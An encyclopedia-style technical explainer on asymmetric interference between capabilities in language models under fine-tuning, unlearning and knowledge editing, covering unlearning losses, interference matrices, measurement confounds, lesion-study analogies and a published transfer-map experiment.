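# Asymmetric interference between capabilities when language models are fine-tuned, unlearned or edited

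## What is asymmetric interference between capabilities?

Asymmetric interference occurs when changing one capability of a trained neural network damages or improves a second, but changing the second does not do the same to the first. In language models, it appears when developers fine-tune a model on a new skill, try to remove a dangerous one, or correct a fact. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model. Training on question answering after mathematics lowered the mathematics score from 66.5 to 59.9, while training in the reverse order barely changed the question-answering score, from 63.3 to 63.0. Each result comes from a single run, and the first run also included a coding stage before the mathematics, so the comparison is not exact.

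### Why a change spreads

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices that combine the signals passing through the network's layers. Training starts from random weights and adjusts all of them, over an enormous quantity of text, to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. Nobody assigns a fact or a skill to particular weights, so what the model knows about anatomy, French grammar and long division ends up in the same matrices.

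Some parts of a model matter more than others for a given subject. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) swapped internal signals between matched hazardous and harmless prompts to find which components of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B carried its hazardous knowledge. The top fifth of the components accounted for about 58% of the effect and the top two fifths for about 79%, while the rest was spread thinly across the remaining components. The knowledge was therefore concentrated enough to target, but not confined to a few components.

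A little calculus shows how an update aimed at one capability reaches another. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the model's losses on capabilities A and B. The gradient $\nabla L_A$ is the direction in which the loss on A rises fastest, so one training step on A moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_A$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation the loss on B then changes by

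$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_B\cdot\nabla L_A .$$

Training on A also helps B if the two gradients point roughly the same way, hurts B if they oppose each other, and has no first-order effect on B if they are at right angles. The dot product of the gradients is the same when A and B are swapped, so for one small step from the same starting weights, interference is equal in both directions. Any asymmetry has to come from what this approximation leaves out, such as large updates, different starting points, unequal amounts of training, or test scores that do not track the loss.

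The general problem is much older than language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involve adding one, then on sums that involve adding two, and its performance on the first set collapsed as it learned the second. They called this catastrophic interference, which most researchers now call catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for a tiny language model that learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Learning each new task wiped out the earlier ones, but mixing in model-generated examples of the old tasks prevented the loss.

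This remedy, known as replay, works only while the model has spare capacity. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, typically hold 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. When Marek and colleagues trained a small model on so much text that it was close to capacity, it could not improve its Spanish without losing English, while a more lightly trained model could. Catastrophic forgetting is the claim that new training overwrites old, and asymmetric interference adds that the outcome depends on which capability is the new one and which is the old.

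### The interventions

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model on prompts paired with the responses a developer wants, and raises the probability of those responses token by token. Refusal training is often the same procedure with refusals as the desired responses.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, a mathematics or question-answering response received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The reward for code was the fraction of tests it passed, and another language model judged the creative writing.

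Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow either kind of training to use fewer computing resources. The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, $U$ and $V$, whose product is added to $W$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training fewer numbers does not always reduce side effects. In one test by Marek and colleagues, a model trained on mathematical text with LoRA learned less and forgot more than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

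Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or skills. The forget set is the data whose content the method tries to remove, and the retain set is the data whose content it tries to preserve. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "unlearning" should mean producing a model nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw the forget set. Most safety work aims only to make the model unable to answer certain questions, and three methods are common in that work.

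Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set $F$. It minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response to it, and the model produces that response with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This loss has no floor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that the push on an example need not weaken once the model has lost it, so the weights keep moving. In their tests general performance fell quickly to zero and the output turned to gibberish.

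Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a repair, compares the model with a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from before unlearning:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

At the start, the two probabilities are equal, so the update matches gradient ascent. As the response becomes less likely, its weight in the update shrinks. With $\beta=1$, a response that has fallen to a ninth of its original probability gets a fifth of its original weight. The value of $\beta$ controls how fast the weight shrinks, and as $\beta$ goes to zero, the method approaches gradient ascent.

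Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal signals instead of its output probabilities. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, describe the usual form: training pushes the signals that forget-set text produces at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector, and holds those for the retain set $R$ where they were. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the signal, $u$ for the random direction and $c$ for its length, the loss is

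$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\left\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\left\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2 .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the weight given to protecting the retain set. Such methods can also have beneficial side effects. When Dang and colleagues replaced the random direction with one associated with truthfulness, the unlearned models scored higher on a truthfulness test than the original models.

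Knowledge editing makes a small weight change meant to replace one fact with another. ROME traces which components the model uses to recall a fact and then edits only those. Its successor, MEMIT, edits many facts at once. It is not obvious which related facts an edit should also change. Yoon and colleagues similarly ask whether a model meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital.

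### Three claims about uneven damage

The treated capability is the skill or knowledge that an intervention trains, removes or edits. A bystander capability is any other capability whose change an experimenter measures afterwards, and an unwanted loss in one is collateral damage. A→B means the effect on B of intervening on A, not the order of training. In the opening example, question answering→mathematics is the drop of 6.6 points.

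Bystanders can be close in subject to the treated capability or far from it. *PreUnlearn* (2026), a method for auditing damage before unlearning, scores passages close to the forget set's subject separately from passages on other subjects. The retain set may also not cover a bystander, in which case the training objective doesn't directly protect it.

Three claims about uneven damage are easy to confuse. The first is that a single intervention damages some untargeted capabilities more than others. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also used an early representation-based method to remove biological and cyber knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's average on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.5%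 to 57.0%. College biology and computer science held up, but virology and computer security fell steeply. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which may partly explain the difference. This result compares A→B with A→C, the effects of one intervention on two other capabilities. It doesn't compare A→B with B→A, because nobody unlearned introductory virology to measure the effect on the hazardous material.

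A capability may also be fragile no matter what developers change. Suppose a model's mathematics score fell five points whether it was fine-tuned on law, poetry or medicine, while its score in each of those subjects fell one point after fine-tuning on mathematics. Every pair that includes mathematics would look asymmetric, but this would be because mathematics is fragile in general, not because of how it relates to law or poetry.

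The directional claim is about a particular pair of capabilities, A and B. Interference between them is asymmetric when the effect on B of treating A (A→B) differs from the effect on A of treating B (B→A) by more than noise and differences in dose can explain. Dose is how strongly the intervention changed the treated capability itself. A pair can meet this definition just because B is fragile, so attributing the asymmetry to the pair also requires comparing how B fares under other interventions. In an interference matrix with treated capabilities as rows and bystanders as columns, the directional claim is about two mirrored cells, while the other two claims are about a row and a column.

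Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, come close to the comparison that the directional claim needs. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of question types, all generated from the same neuroscience papers. On Qwen3-32B, replacing an average question type in the mixture with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, by 5.3 percentage points. Replacing an average question type with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. Each effect is measured against the average training question type for that target, so the gap cannot be due alone to a target on which models score badly after any training. It could still be due to a training question type that is worse than average for every target.

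### Why it matters for safety

Developers want to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, or teach it to refuse certain requests, without losing the knowledge of medicine and biology and the reasoning ability that make it useful. Hazardous and useful capabilities are hard to separate. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of vaccine and antibody design, which draw on much the same biology as making a virus more transmissible.

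*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) measures the loss in Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. Its average for "ordinary questions" covers biology, virology and non-technical subjects from MMLU.

| Model | Hazardous biology, % correct | Ordinary questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before intervention | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| After refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| After RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |

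Guessing would score about 25% on these four-option questions, so the 1.9% reflects refusals rather than ignorance. The figures are averages over three runs, and the balance between safety and usefulness after refusal training varied widely from run to run. The choice of method also matters. Das and Roy found that gradient ascent kept 87.4% of Qwen3-8B's general performance, while their own method, which confines the update to selected components and directions, kept 95.8% at a similar level of forgetting. Collateral damage therefore depends on the model and the procedure as well as the two subjects.

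When interference is asymmetric, a developer can't learn what happens in both directions by testing only the easier one. For example, if fine-tuning a model on medicine leaves its hazardous knowledge intact, removing the hazardous knowledge could still damage its medical knowledge. The similarity between two subjects can't predict this difference on its own, because it is the same in both directions. However, a developer who has to add two skills in sequence may be able to choose the less damaging order.

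### Candidate explanations

Three explanations for the asymmetry come up most often. The frequency explanation is that knowledge which appears often in the training data is more firmly established, so changing a common fact disturbs a rare neighbour more than the reverse. The hierarchy explanation is that specific knowledge depends on general knowledge, so removing the general part also removes the specific part. Li and colleagues use similar reasoning: they expect that making a model unlearn research on enhanced pathogens would also remove much of what it knows about developing novel viruses. The overlap explanation is that two capabilities interfere because they use the same internal components. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 24 pairs of tasks, more overlap went with a larger decline on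 the task left out of training. Overlap alone cannot explain the direction of the asymmetry, however, because A shares as many components with B as B shares with A.

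## How is asymmetry measured, and what can imitate it?

Comparing A→B with B→A takes two interventions, each on a fresh copy of the same model. One treats A and tests B, and the other treats B and tests A. Doing this for every pair in a set of capabilities fills in the interference matrix $M$, where $M(i\to j)$ is the damage to capability $j$ after treating capability $i$. Positive entries are losses and negative entries are improvements.

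Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, set out rules for building such a matrix and tried them on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They unlearned 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 kinds of scene, one at a time, with each of three methods. This produced 900 models, and testing each one on all the concepts in its set required 360,000 images. They recommend testing all pairs because no theory yet predicts which ones will interfere.

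### Testing the matrix for symmetry

The simplest test of symmetry correlates the off-diagonal entries of $M$ with those of its transpose, $M^\top$, pairing each effect A→B with its reverse, B→A. The test omits the diagonal, which holds each treatment's effect on its own target. A symmetric matrix gives a correlation $r$ of 1. Siboni and Rostami got between 0.26 and 0.30 for their transfer map, a matrix of how much each type of training question helps or hurts every other type.

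A second statistic, the skew fraction, compares the size of the asymmetric part with the size of the whole matrix:

$$s=\frac{\left\|(M-M^\top)/2\right\|}{\|M\|}.$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. The fraction is 0 for a symmetric matrix, and 1 if every effect is matched by an effect of equal size and opposite sign in the other direction. When the entries average zero, $s=\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$, so Siboni and Rostami's correlations correspond to skew fractions of about 0.6. Entries uncorrelated with their mirror images would give about 0.71.

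The two statistics can disagree when every treatment damages everything. Adding five points of damage to every cell of a matrix that averages zero leaves $r$ unchanged but lowers $s$, because the added damage is the same in both directions.

Noise alone lowers the correlation between the matrix and its transpose. Suppose the true effects are symmetric and vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each measurement has an independent error of the same size. Half the variance in the matrix is then error, so the expected correlation with the transpose is 0.5 instead of 1. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds shows how much of the shortfall is noise. If the first matrix correlates with the second no better than with the second's transpose, noise accounts for the apparent asymmetry. Errors can also be shared across entries, since a single bad measurement of $j$'s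 score before treatment shifts the whole of $j$'s column. Benitez Pereira and colleagues found that they had added noise by mistake when, for people and scenes, they compared images generated from different random seeds before and after unlearning instead of using matching seeds.

The asymmetry of a pair is $D(i,j)=M(i\to j)-M(j\to i)$. To put a confidence interval on it with a bootstrap, the experimenter resamples the runs and test questions with replacement, recomputes $D$ thousands of times and keeps the middle 95% of the results. Siboni and Rostami tested their pairs this way. But a set of 100 concepts has 4,950 pairs, and about 250 of these intervals would exclude zero by chance even if the true matrix were symmetric. The experimenter therefore has to correct for the number of tests or choose the pairs in advance.

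### General effects and pair-specific effects

A difference that survives these tests may still come from general effects such as fragility, which a simple model makes precise. Suppose that treating $i$ does the same amount of damage, $a(i)$, to everything, and that $j$ loses the same amount, $b(j)$, whatever the treatment. Then

$$M(i\to j)=a(i)+b(j),$$

and subtracting the reverse effect gives

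$$D(i,j)=[a(i)-b(i)]-[a(j)-b(j)].$$

The difference between A→B and B→A is zero only if damage caused minus damage suffered is the same for both capabilities. If treating A lowers every other capability by 4 points and treating B lowers every other by 1, and fragility adds 1 point to the damage A suffers and 3 to the damage B suffers, then A→B is 7 points (4 + 3) and B→A is 2 (1 + 1), even though A and B have no special relation.

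Testing whether this has happened takes at least three capabilities, because with two there are only two off-diagonal cells and an additive model fits any two numbers. Three capabilities give six off-diagonal cells, and the additive model has five free parameters, which leaves one constraint to test, that the differences cancel around the triangle: $D(A,B)+D(B,C)+D(C,A)=0$. If the sum is clearly not zero, at least one pair has an effect of its own. With a larger matrix, the experimenter can fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares, subtract them and test what remains for symmetry.

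The I-CARE measures include averages that correspond to these two terms: the mean damage a concept causes when it is unlearned, and the mean damage it suffers when other concepts are unlearned. The damage to the most affected non-target concept also depended on which breed the experimenters removed. With one method, this damage was greatest when they removed sheepdogs and cattle dogs and least when they removed spitz and primitive breeds.

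General effects alone cannot explain some other results. With another method, SPARE, removing a scene did the most damage to other scenes of the same type, whether sports or non-sports. No single ranking of scenes by fragility can produce both patterns. But this pair-specific interference can be equally strong in both directions, so it does not by itself show asymmetry.

### Dose

Interference can look asymmetric because one intervention was stronger than the other. Suppose that removing capability A raises the loss on A by 3.0 and on B by 0.6, while removing B raises the loss on B by 1.0 and on A by 0.2. Removing A does three times as much damage to B as the reverse, but it also raises the loss on its own target three times as much. Per unit of forgetting, the damage is $0.6/3.0=0.2$ in one direction and $0.2/1.0=0.2$ in the other, so there is no asymmetry.

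Dividing by the dose is valid only if damage grows in proportion to forgetting. If damage grew with the square of forgetting, the same numbers would give about 0.07 for A→B and 0.2 for B→A, and the direction of the asymmetry would reverse. A safer method is to run each intervention at several strengths, plot the damage against the forgetting achieved, and compare the two curves at the same dose. A single ratio, such as the damage ratio in *PreUnlearn*, is quicker to compute but can't show the shape of the curve.

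Benitez Pereira and colleagues call their version of this adjustment equalisation. They tuned the three unlearning methods by hand to get similar results on people and scenes, but the methods still differed greatly, and one did far more collateral damage than the others. They also tried to match the methods on damage to retained concepts, which risks removing part of the difference the study is meant to measure. Matching the methods also does not equalise forgetting across concepts. Under SPARE, forgetting varied widely between scenes, so comparing two scenes would still require a separate correction for dose.

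### Scores that imitate asymmetry

Unequal baselines can limit how much damage a test shows. On a four-option test, a model that starts at 90% on A and 30% on B can lose 65 points on A before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing, but only 5 on B. B→A interference could then look larger than A→B even if each intervention erased all knowledge of the other skill. A ceiling can also hide damage, because a model may lose much of a skill and still pass a test that was too easy for it.

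Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has the opposite problem of magnifying damage where the baseline is already poor. It is the exponential of the average loss, so a rise of 0.2 in the loss always multiplies it by 1.22. That adds 1.1 to a perplexity of 5 but 8.9 to a perplexity of 40. Accuracy may not change at all, since the probability of a correct answer can fall from 90% to 50% while that answer remains the model's first choice. Both directions of interference need the same measure, and comparing losses depends less on the starting point than comparing perplexities.

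A low score may also reflect suppressed output rather than lost knowledge. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two in small language models trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules, but they could still interpret those rules in the input for orders of magnitude more training steps. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

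Interference can look asymmetric if one intervention hides a capability and the other erases it, or if the experimenter stops one of them earlier. Brief fine-tuning can help distinguish a hidden capability from an erased one, because a hidden capability should return faster than one the model has to learn from scratch. Yoon and colleagues recommend using a model that never saw the forgotten data as the baseline for this comparison.

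### Unequal data and tuning

The choice of retain set can create or remove damage almost entirely. Benitez Pereira and colleagues used SPARE to unlearn "football field" with different retain sets, and scored how well the model's images matched their prompts. When the retain set contained only sports scenes, the score for an indoor basketball court fell by 0.1 points. When it contained no sports scenes, the score fell by 15.5. Stronger unlearning can't explain the gap, because the score for the football field itself fell by about 15 points both times. The test covered only one concept and one method, but the effect is large enough to hide most differences between A→B and B→A. So if the retain set includes B when the experimenter removes A, it has to include as much data on A when the experimenter removes B.

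Several of the I-CARE rules guard against such differences:

- Every concept must have the same number of images, at least ten, and the original model must draw all the concepts equally well.
- Each retain set should contain all the other concepts, and the mix of images should be similar from one concept to the next.
- The concepts should resemble one another closely enough for interference to appear, and most standard models should recognise them by name.
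- All concepts must be at the same level of abstraction, and none may contain another. "George W. Bush" and "the USA president during 9/11" could not both be in the set.

The rule on abstraction removes an obvious source of one-way damage. It also prevents studies that follow it from testing whether removing a general concept does more harm than removing a specific one.

Unequal tuning can also make interference look asymmetric. If a developer spends a week finding settings that remove A cleanly and only an afternoon on B, removing B will probably do more collateral damage. Giving both directions the same search budget and stopping rule avoids this.

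### Dissociations and lesion studies

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem when they infer how the mind is organised from the effects of brain damage. In a single dissociation, a lesion impairs one ability and spares another. For example, some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024, *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*). A double dissociation adds a second lesion with the reverse pattern. In the textbook case, described in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

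A single dissociation is weak evidence because the impaired task may be harder. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, which is about using magnetic pulses to temporarily disrupt the brain, lists related confounds: one task may be less sensitive than the other, or one process may be harder to measure.

Asymmetric interference has the same weakness. Suppose A and B depend on a single resource, and the model has 100 units of it. A needs 40 units to work and B needs 80. Removing A cuts the resource to 30, so both fail. Removing B cuts it to 60, so only B fails. Interference is severe for A→B and zero for B→A, but only because B is harder, needing more of the resource, and because removing A cut the resource further.

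A double dissociation rules this explanation out. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. The proof assumes that the scores on two tasks depend on one process, and that neither score falls when the process gets stronger. If the first score is higher after lesion 2 than after lesion 1 and the second score is lower, the process would have to be both stronger and weaker after lesion 2, which is impossible. To show that B is not just the first thing to break, an experimenter therefore needs another treatment that damages A and spares B.

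Even that would not prove that A and B use separate mechanisms. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reports an experiment in which a distracting spatial task harmed only nonverbal memory, while a distracting speech task harmed both verbal and nonverbal memory. A mathematical model with no separate verbal and spatial modules reproduced this one-way pattern and a double dissociation from an earlier study. The model assumed only that the tasks differ in the features people encode.

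Researchers can lesion a language model far more precisely than a brain. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to choosing the right answer and selected the top 0.1%. While the model worked on a different task, they replaced those neurons' activity with the values from the alternative version of the problem. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

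| Domain | Lesion's effect on other tasks in the domain | Lesion's effect on other domains | Effect of other domains' lesions on this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language lesions spared reasoning and vice versa, which is a double dissociation. Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain this, since average accuracy before the lesions was 81% to 85% in every domain. For social reasoning, however, the difference between damage inside and outside the domain was not statistically significant.

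Social reasoning also seems to be damaged more by lesions in the other domains (3.7 points) than those domains are by social lesions (2.0). But although every lesion covered the same number of neurons, social lesions did much less damage in their own domain. They lowered scores there by only 7.9 points, whereas lesions in the other three domains lowered their own scores by about 26 on average, weighted by the number of tasks. Dividing the damage a lesion does elsewhere by the damage it does in its own domain gives roughly 0.25 for social lesions and 0.15 for the effect of the other lesions on social reasoning, which reverses the apparent direction. The calculation is rough, because Han and colleagues did not count a lesion's effect on the task they had used to choose the neurons. It shows why *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) lists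 lesion size among the variables that researchers need to control.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, controlled for dose more directly. They set weights to zero in five models of about a billion parameters and scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia. Damage to the attention parts, which move information between words, caused different symptoms from damage to the feed-forward parts, which process each word's signal separately. The symptoms still differed when they compared lesions with a similar total number of symptoms. In a 7-billion-parameter model, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so two parts could look equally harmless there only because both lesions were too weak.

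The two tests in a lesion study must also be able to fail independently. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to separate comprehension from production in GPT-2 and similar models, but concluded that the tests could not do this. A model passed the comprehension test if it gave the right word a higher probability than one wrong alternative, and passed the production test if the right word was the most probable in its whole vocabulary. Passing the production test therefore guaranteed passing the comprehension test, so no lesion could destroy comprehension and spare production. Both damage scores also included the probability of the right word, which made them fall together, and several indices of selective damage mainly tracked the size of the lesion.

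Interference studies can make the same mistake when one test requires the knowledge that another measures. If multi-step questions need the facts covered by a test of definitions, losing those facts lowers both scores, but losing the ability to combine them lowers only the multi-step score.

Lesion studies measure what a capability depends on while the model is running. Fine-tuning and unlearning change the weights and can disturb neurons that a lesion would not affect. A clean double dissociation under lesions therefore doesn't guarantee that training on one capability will leave the other unchanged.

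### Which losses count as damage?

All the comparisons so far measure capability loss relative to the original model. For unlearning in the strict sense that Yoon and colleagues defend, the comparison should be with a model retrained without the forget set. If the retrained model lacks some wider skill that the forget set contributed to, the unlearned model should lack it too. Their example is a model that became better at mathematics by training on another company's reasoning traces without permission. Unlearning would have to remove the general improvement as well as stop the model from repeating those solutions.

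Under this standard, collateral damage is only the loss beyond what retraining would cause. Suppose that unlearning A lowers B's score by 6 points and unlearning B lowers A's score by 1 point. If retraining without A would have lowered B's score by 5 points, and retraining without B would not have lowered A's score, the excess loss is 1 point in each direction. The 5-point difference in raw losses therefore comes from what the model learned from the data, not from a fault in the unlearning method.

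Yong, Ong and Chan (*Erased, but Not Gone*, 2026) made this kind of comparison with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain repeatedly. They used several unlearning methods to remove one class of images, and trained ten reference models without that class. They then measured whether unlearning had moved the model's internal representations in the same direction as retraining, on a scale where 1 is the same direction, 0 is unrelated and −1 is opposite.

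| Model | Forget data | Retain data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another retrained model | 0.956 | 0.543 | 0.413 |
| POUR-P | 0.816 | 0.401 | 0.415 |
| Amnesiac | 0.767 | 0.278 | 0.489 |
| SCRUB | 0.925 | −0.280 | 1.205 |
| SSD | 0.884 | −0.336 | 1.220 |

The unlearning method SCRUB had almost perfect accuracy results, with 0% on the removed class and 99% on the rest. Internally, it shifted the representations of the forget data much as retraining did, but shifted those of the retain data in a somewhat opposite direction. Even a separately retrained model matches retraining more closely on one kind of data than the other, with a gap of 0.413, so only the excess over that baseline counts against a method. The excess is about 0.79 for SCRUB and almost nothing for POUR-P, although POUR-P still matched retraining less well than the other retrained model did on both kinds of data. Each gap comes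 from a single intervention, so it is evidence of uneven damage but not of whether interference is stronger in one direction than the other.

Retraining a frontier language model for every cell of a matrix would be too expensive. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller-scale retraining study or a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set. They also acknowledge that a retrained model may not be what a developer wants, because it may invent answers where it lacks evidence or still output the facts targeted for removal after learning them from other documents.

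Most safety work aims only to stop a model from helping with certain tasks. No forget set defines that goal, so retraining can't determine which losses are correct. The developer has to list in advance the knowledge the model should keep, and adding or removing a topic such as basic virology changes which entries in the matrix count as collateral damage.

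## Does training on one skill affect another equally in both directions?

The effects are usually unequal. When researchers fine-tune a model on one skill at a time and test the others, training on skill A often changes skill B by a different amount than training on B changes A, and sometimes one effect is a gain and the other a loss. Much of this asymmetry comes from a few tests whose scores rise after almost any training. The best evidence of asymmetry between a particular pair of skills comes from an experiment that kept the subject matter nearly constant and the amount of training data fixed.

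### Earlier work on directed transfer

Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018), in *Taskonomy*, mapped directed transfer among 26 vision tasks. They trained a network on one task, froze it, and trained a small extra network to solve another task from its internal representations. Transfer from surface normals (the directions that surfaces face) to depth worked better than transfer from depth to normals, even though normals can be computed from depth by differentiation. However, the study measured how useful one task's representations are for learning another, not how training on one task affects a model that can already do the other.

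*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) presents a directed graph of skills. An arrow runs from A to B if a model needs no more data to learn B from an equal mixture of A and B than from B alone. In one of the surprising cases, a model learned the ones digit in three-digit addition in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit, although working out the ones digit doesn't require the tens. The published heatmaps set negative effects to zero, so they can't show whether training on one skill harms another. *TaskWeb* (2023) measured transfer between pairs of 22 language tasks, and Siboni and Rostami cite it as evidence that transfer can help in one direction and hurt in the other. The tasks came from separate datasets, so a difference between directions could come from the content as well as the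 skill.

### The transfer map

Siboni and Rostami reduced this problem by generating every task from the same 110 papers on the control of movement. GPT-5-mini turned passages from the 88 oldest papers into training examples and passages from the 22 newest into 14,618 test questions. The eight task types were definitions, fill-in-the-blank questions, matching terms to definitions, multiple choice with one correct option, multiple choice with several correct options, causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques of a study's methods.

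To build the map, they fine-tuned fresh copies of a model with LoRA, each on 6,000 examples divided equally among one to six task types (the sources). The mixture always excluded the task type being measured (the target), so the target's score depended on what the model had learned from other tasks. They tested 94 mixtures on Qwen3-32B and 94 on Mistral-24B. The study took 751 runs in total, including runs on four smaller Qwen3 models and a second corpus.

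For each target $T$, they then fitted the regression

$$y_T(m)=\mu_T+\sum_{S\neq T}\beta_{S\to T}\,z_S+\varepsilon .$$

Here $y_T(m)$ is the accuracy on $T$ after training on mixture $m$, and $z_S$ is 1 if the mixture includes source $S$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_{S\to T}$ is the estimated effect of including $S$, $\mu_T$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Each entry in the map is a coefficient minus the average for its target, so a positive entry means that the source is better than average for that target. The model explained about three quarters of the variation in each target's accuracy on mixtures left out of the fit, for both Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B. The map can also forecast the results of new mixtures.

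Siboni and Rostami compared the two directions for each of the 28 pairs, using 95% confidence intervals, because the correlation of about 0.3 between the map and its transpose does not show which pairs are asymmetric. The directions differed in 14 pairs on Qwen3-32B and 13 on Mistral-24B. If the map were symmetric, one or two pairs would differ by chance. In 3 pairs on Qwen3-32B and 4 on Mistral-24B, the two effects had opposite signs and each was distinguishable from zero.

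The table gives the five largest asymmetries on Qwen3-32B, in percentage points. The uncentred effects add back each target's average coefficient.

| A and B | A→B, centred | B→A, centred | A→B, uncentred | B→A, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal explanations and multi-hop | +2.55 | +10.71 | +2.38 | +13.11 |
| Definitions and multi-hop | +5.27 | −1.24 | +5.10 | −1.92 |
| Critiques and multi-hop | −9.72 | −3.85 | −9.89 | −3.45 |
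| Critiques and causal explanations | −2.37 | +3.11 | +0.03 | +3.51 |
| Causal explanations and definitions | −2.25 | +2.49 | −2.93 | +4.89 |

For definitions and multi-hop questions, the gain in multi-hop accuracy has a 95% interval of 3.55 to 6.84 points, and the loss in accuracy on definitions has one of 0.75 to 1.68 points. Without centring, that loss grows to 1.92 points, so adding multi-hop questions to a mixture reduced accuracy on definitions in absolute terms, not only relative to an average addition.

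Three pairs have opposite signs on Qwen3-32B, but only two keep them without centring. The exception is critiques and causal explanations. The average source improves causal explanations by 2.40 points, while the uncentred effect of critiques on them is almost exactly zero, so the effect of critiques is clearly negative only after centring.

### Substitution within a budget

Even the uncentred figures don't measure how much a source harms the original model. With a fixed budget of 6,000 examples, a mixture of three sources has 2,000 of each, and adding a fourth cuts that to 1,500. A source can therefore have a negative entry because it displaces more useful examples. Suppose a model scores 20% on definitions before fine-tuning, 30% after fine-tuning on most other task types and 26% after fine-tuning on multi-hop questions. The multi-hop questions improved its score on definitions, but their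 entry in the map would be negative.

The uncentred figures also assume that having more sources in a mixture has no benefit of its own. The regression can't separate such a benefit from the average benefit of each source, because the number of sources is the sum of the $z_S$ terms. If variety added one point per source, every uncentred coefficient would be one point too high, but the fit would be equally good and the centred entries would not change.

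Siboni and Rostami also did not adjust the effect of A on B for how much the model had learned about A. Each source in a mixture supplied the same number of examples, but sources with longer answers provided more text to learn from. However, answer length had almost no correlation with the effects (0.05 across all the map's entries).

Part of an effect could also reflect writing style, because a written answer counted as correct if a separate model rated it similar enough to a reference answer. Siboni and Rostami checked this in eight comparisons between a selected mixture and an equal mixture of all seven sources. When they counted only single-sentence answers, the two largest effects stayed nearly the same, but two others disappeared or reversed.

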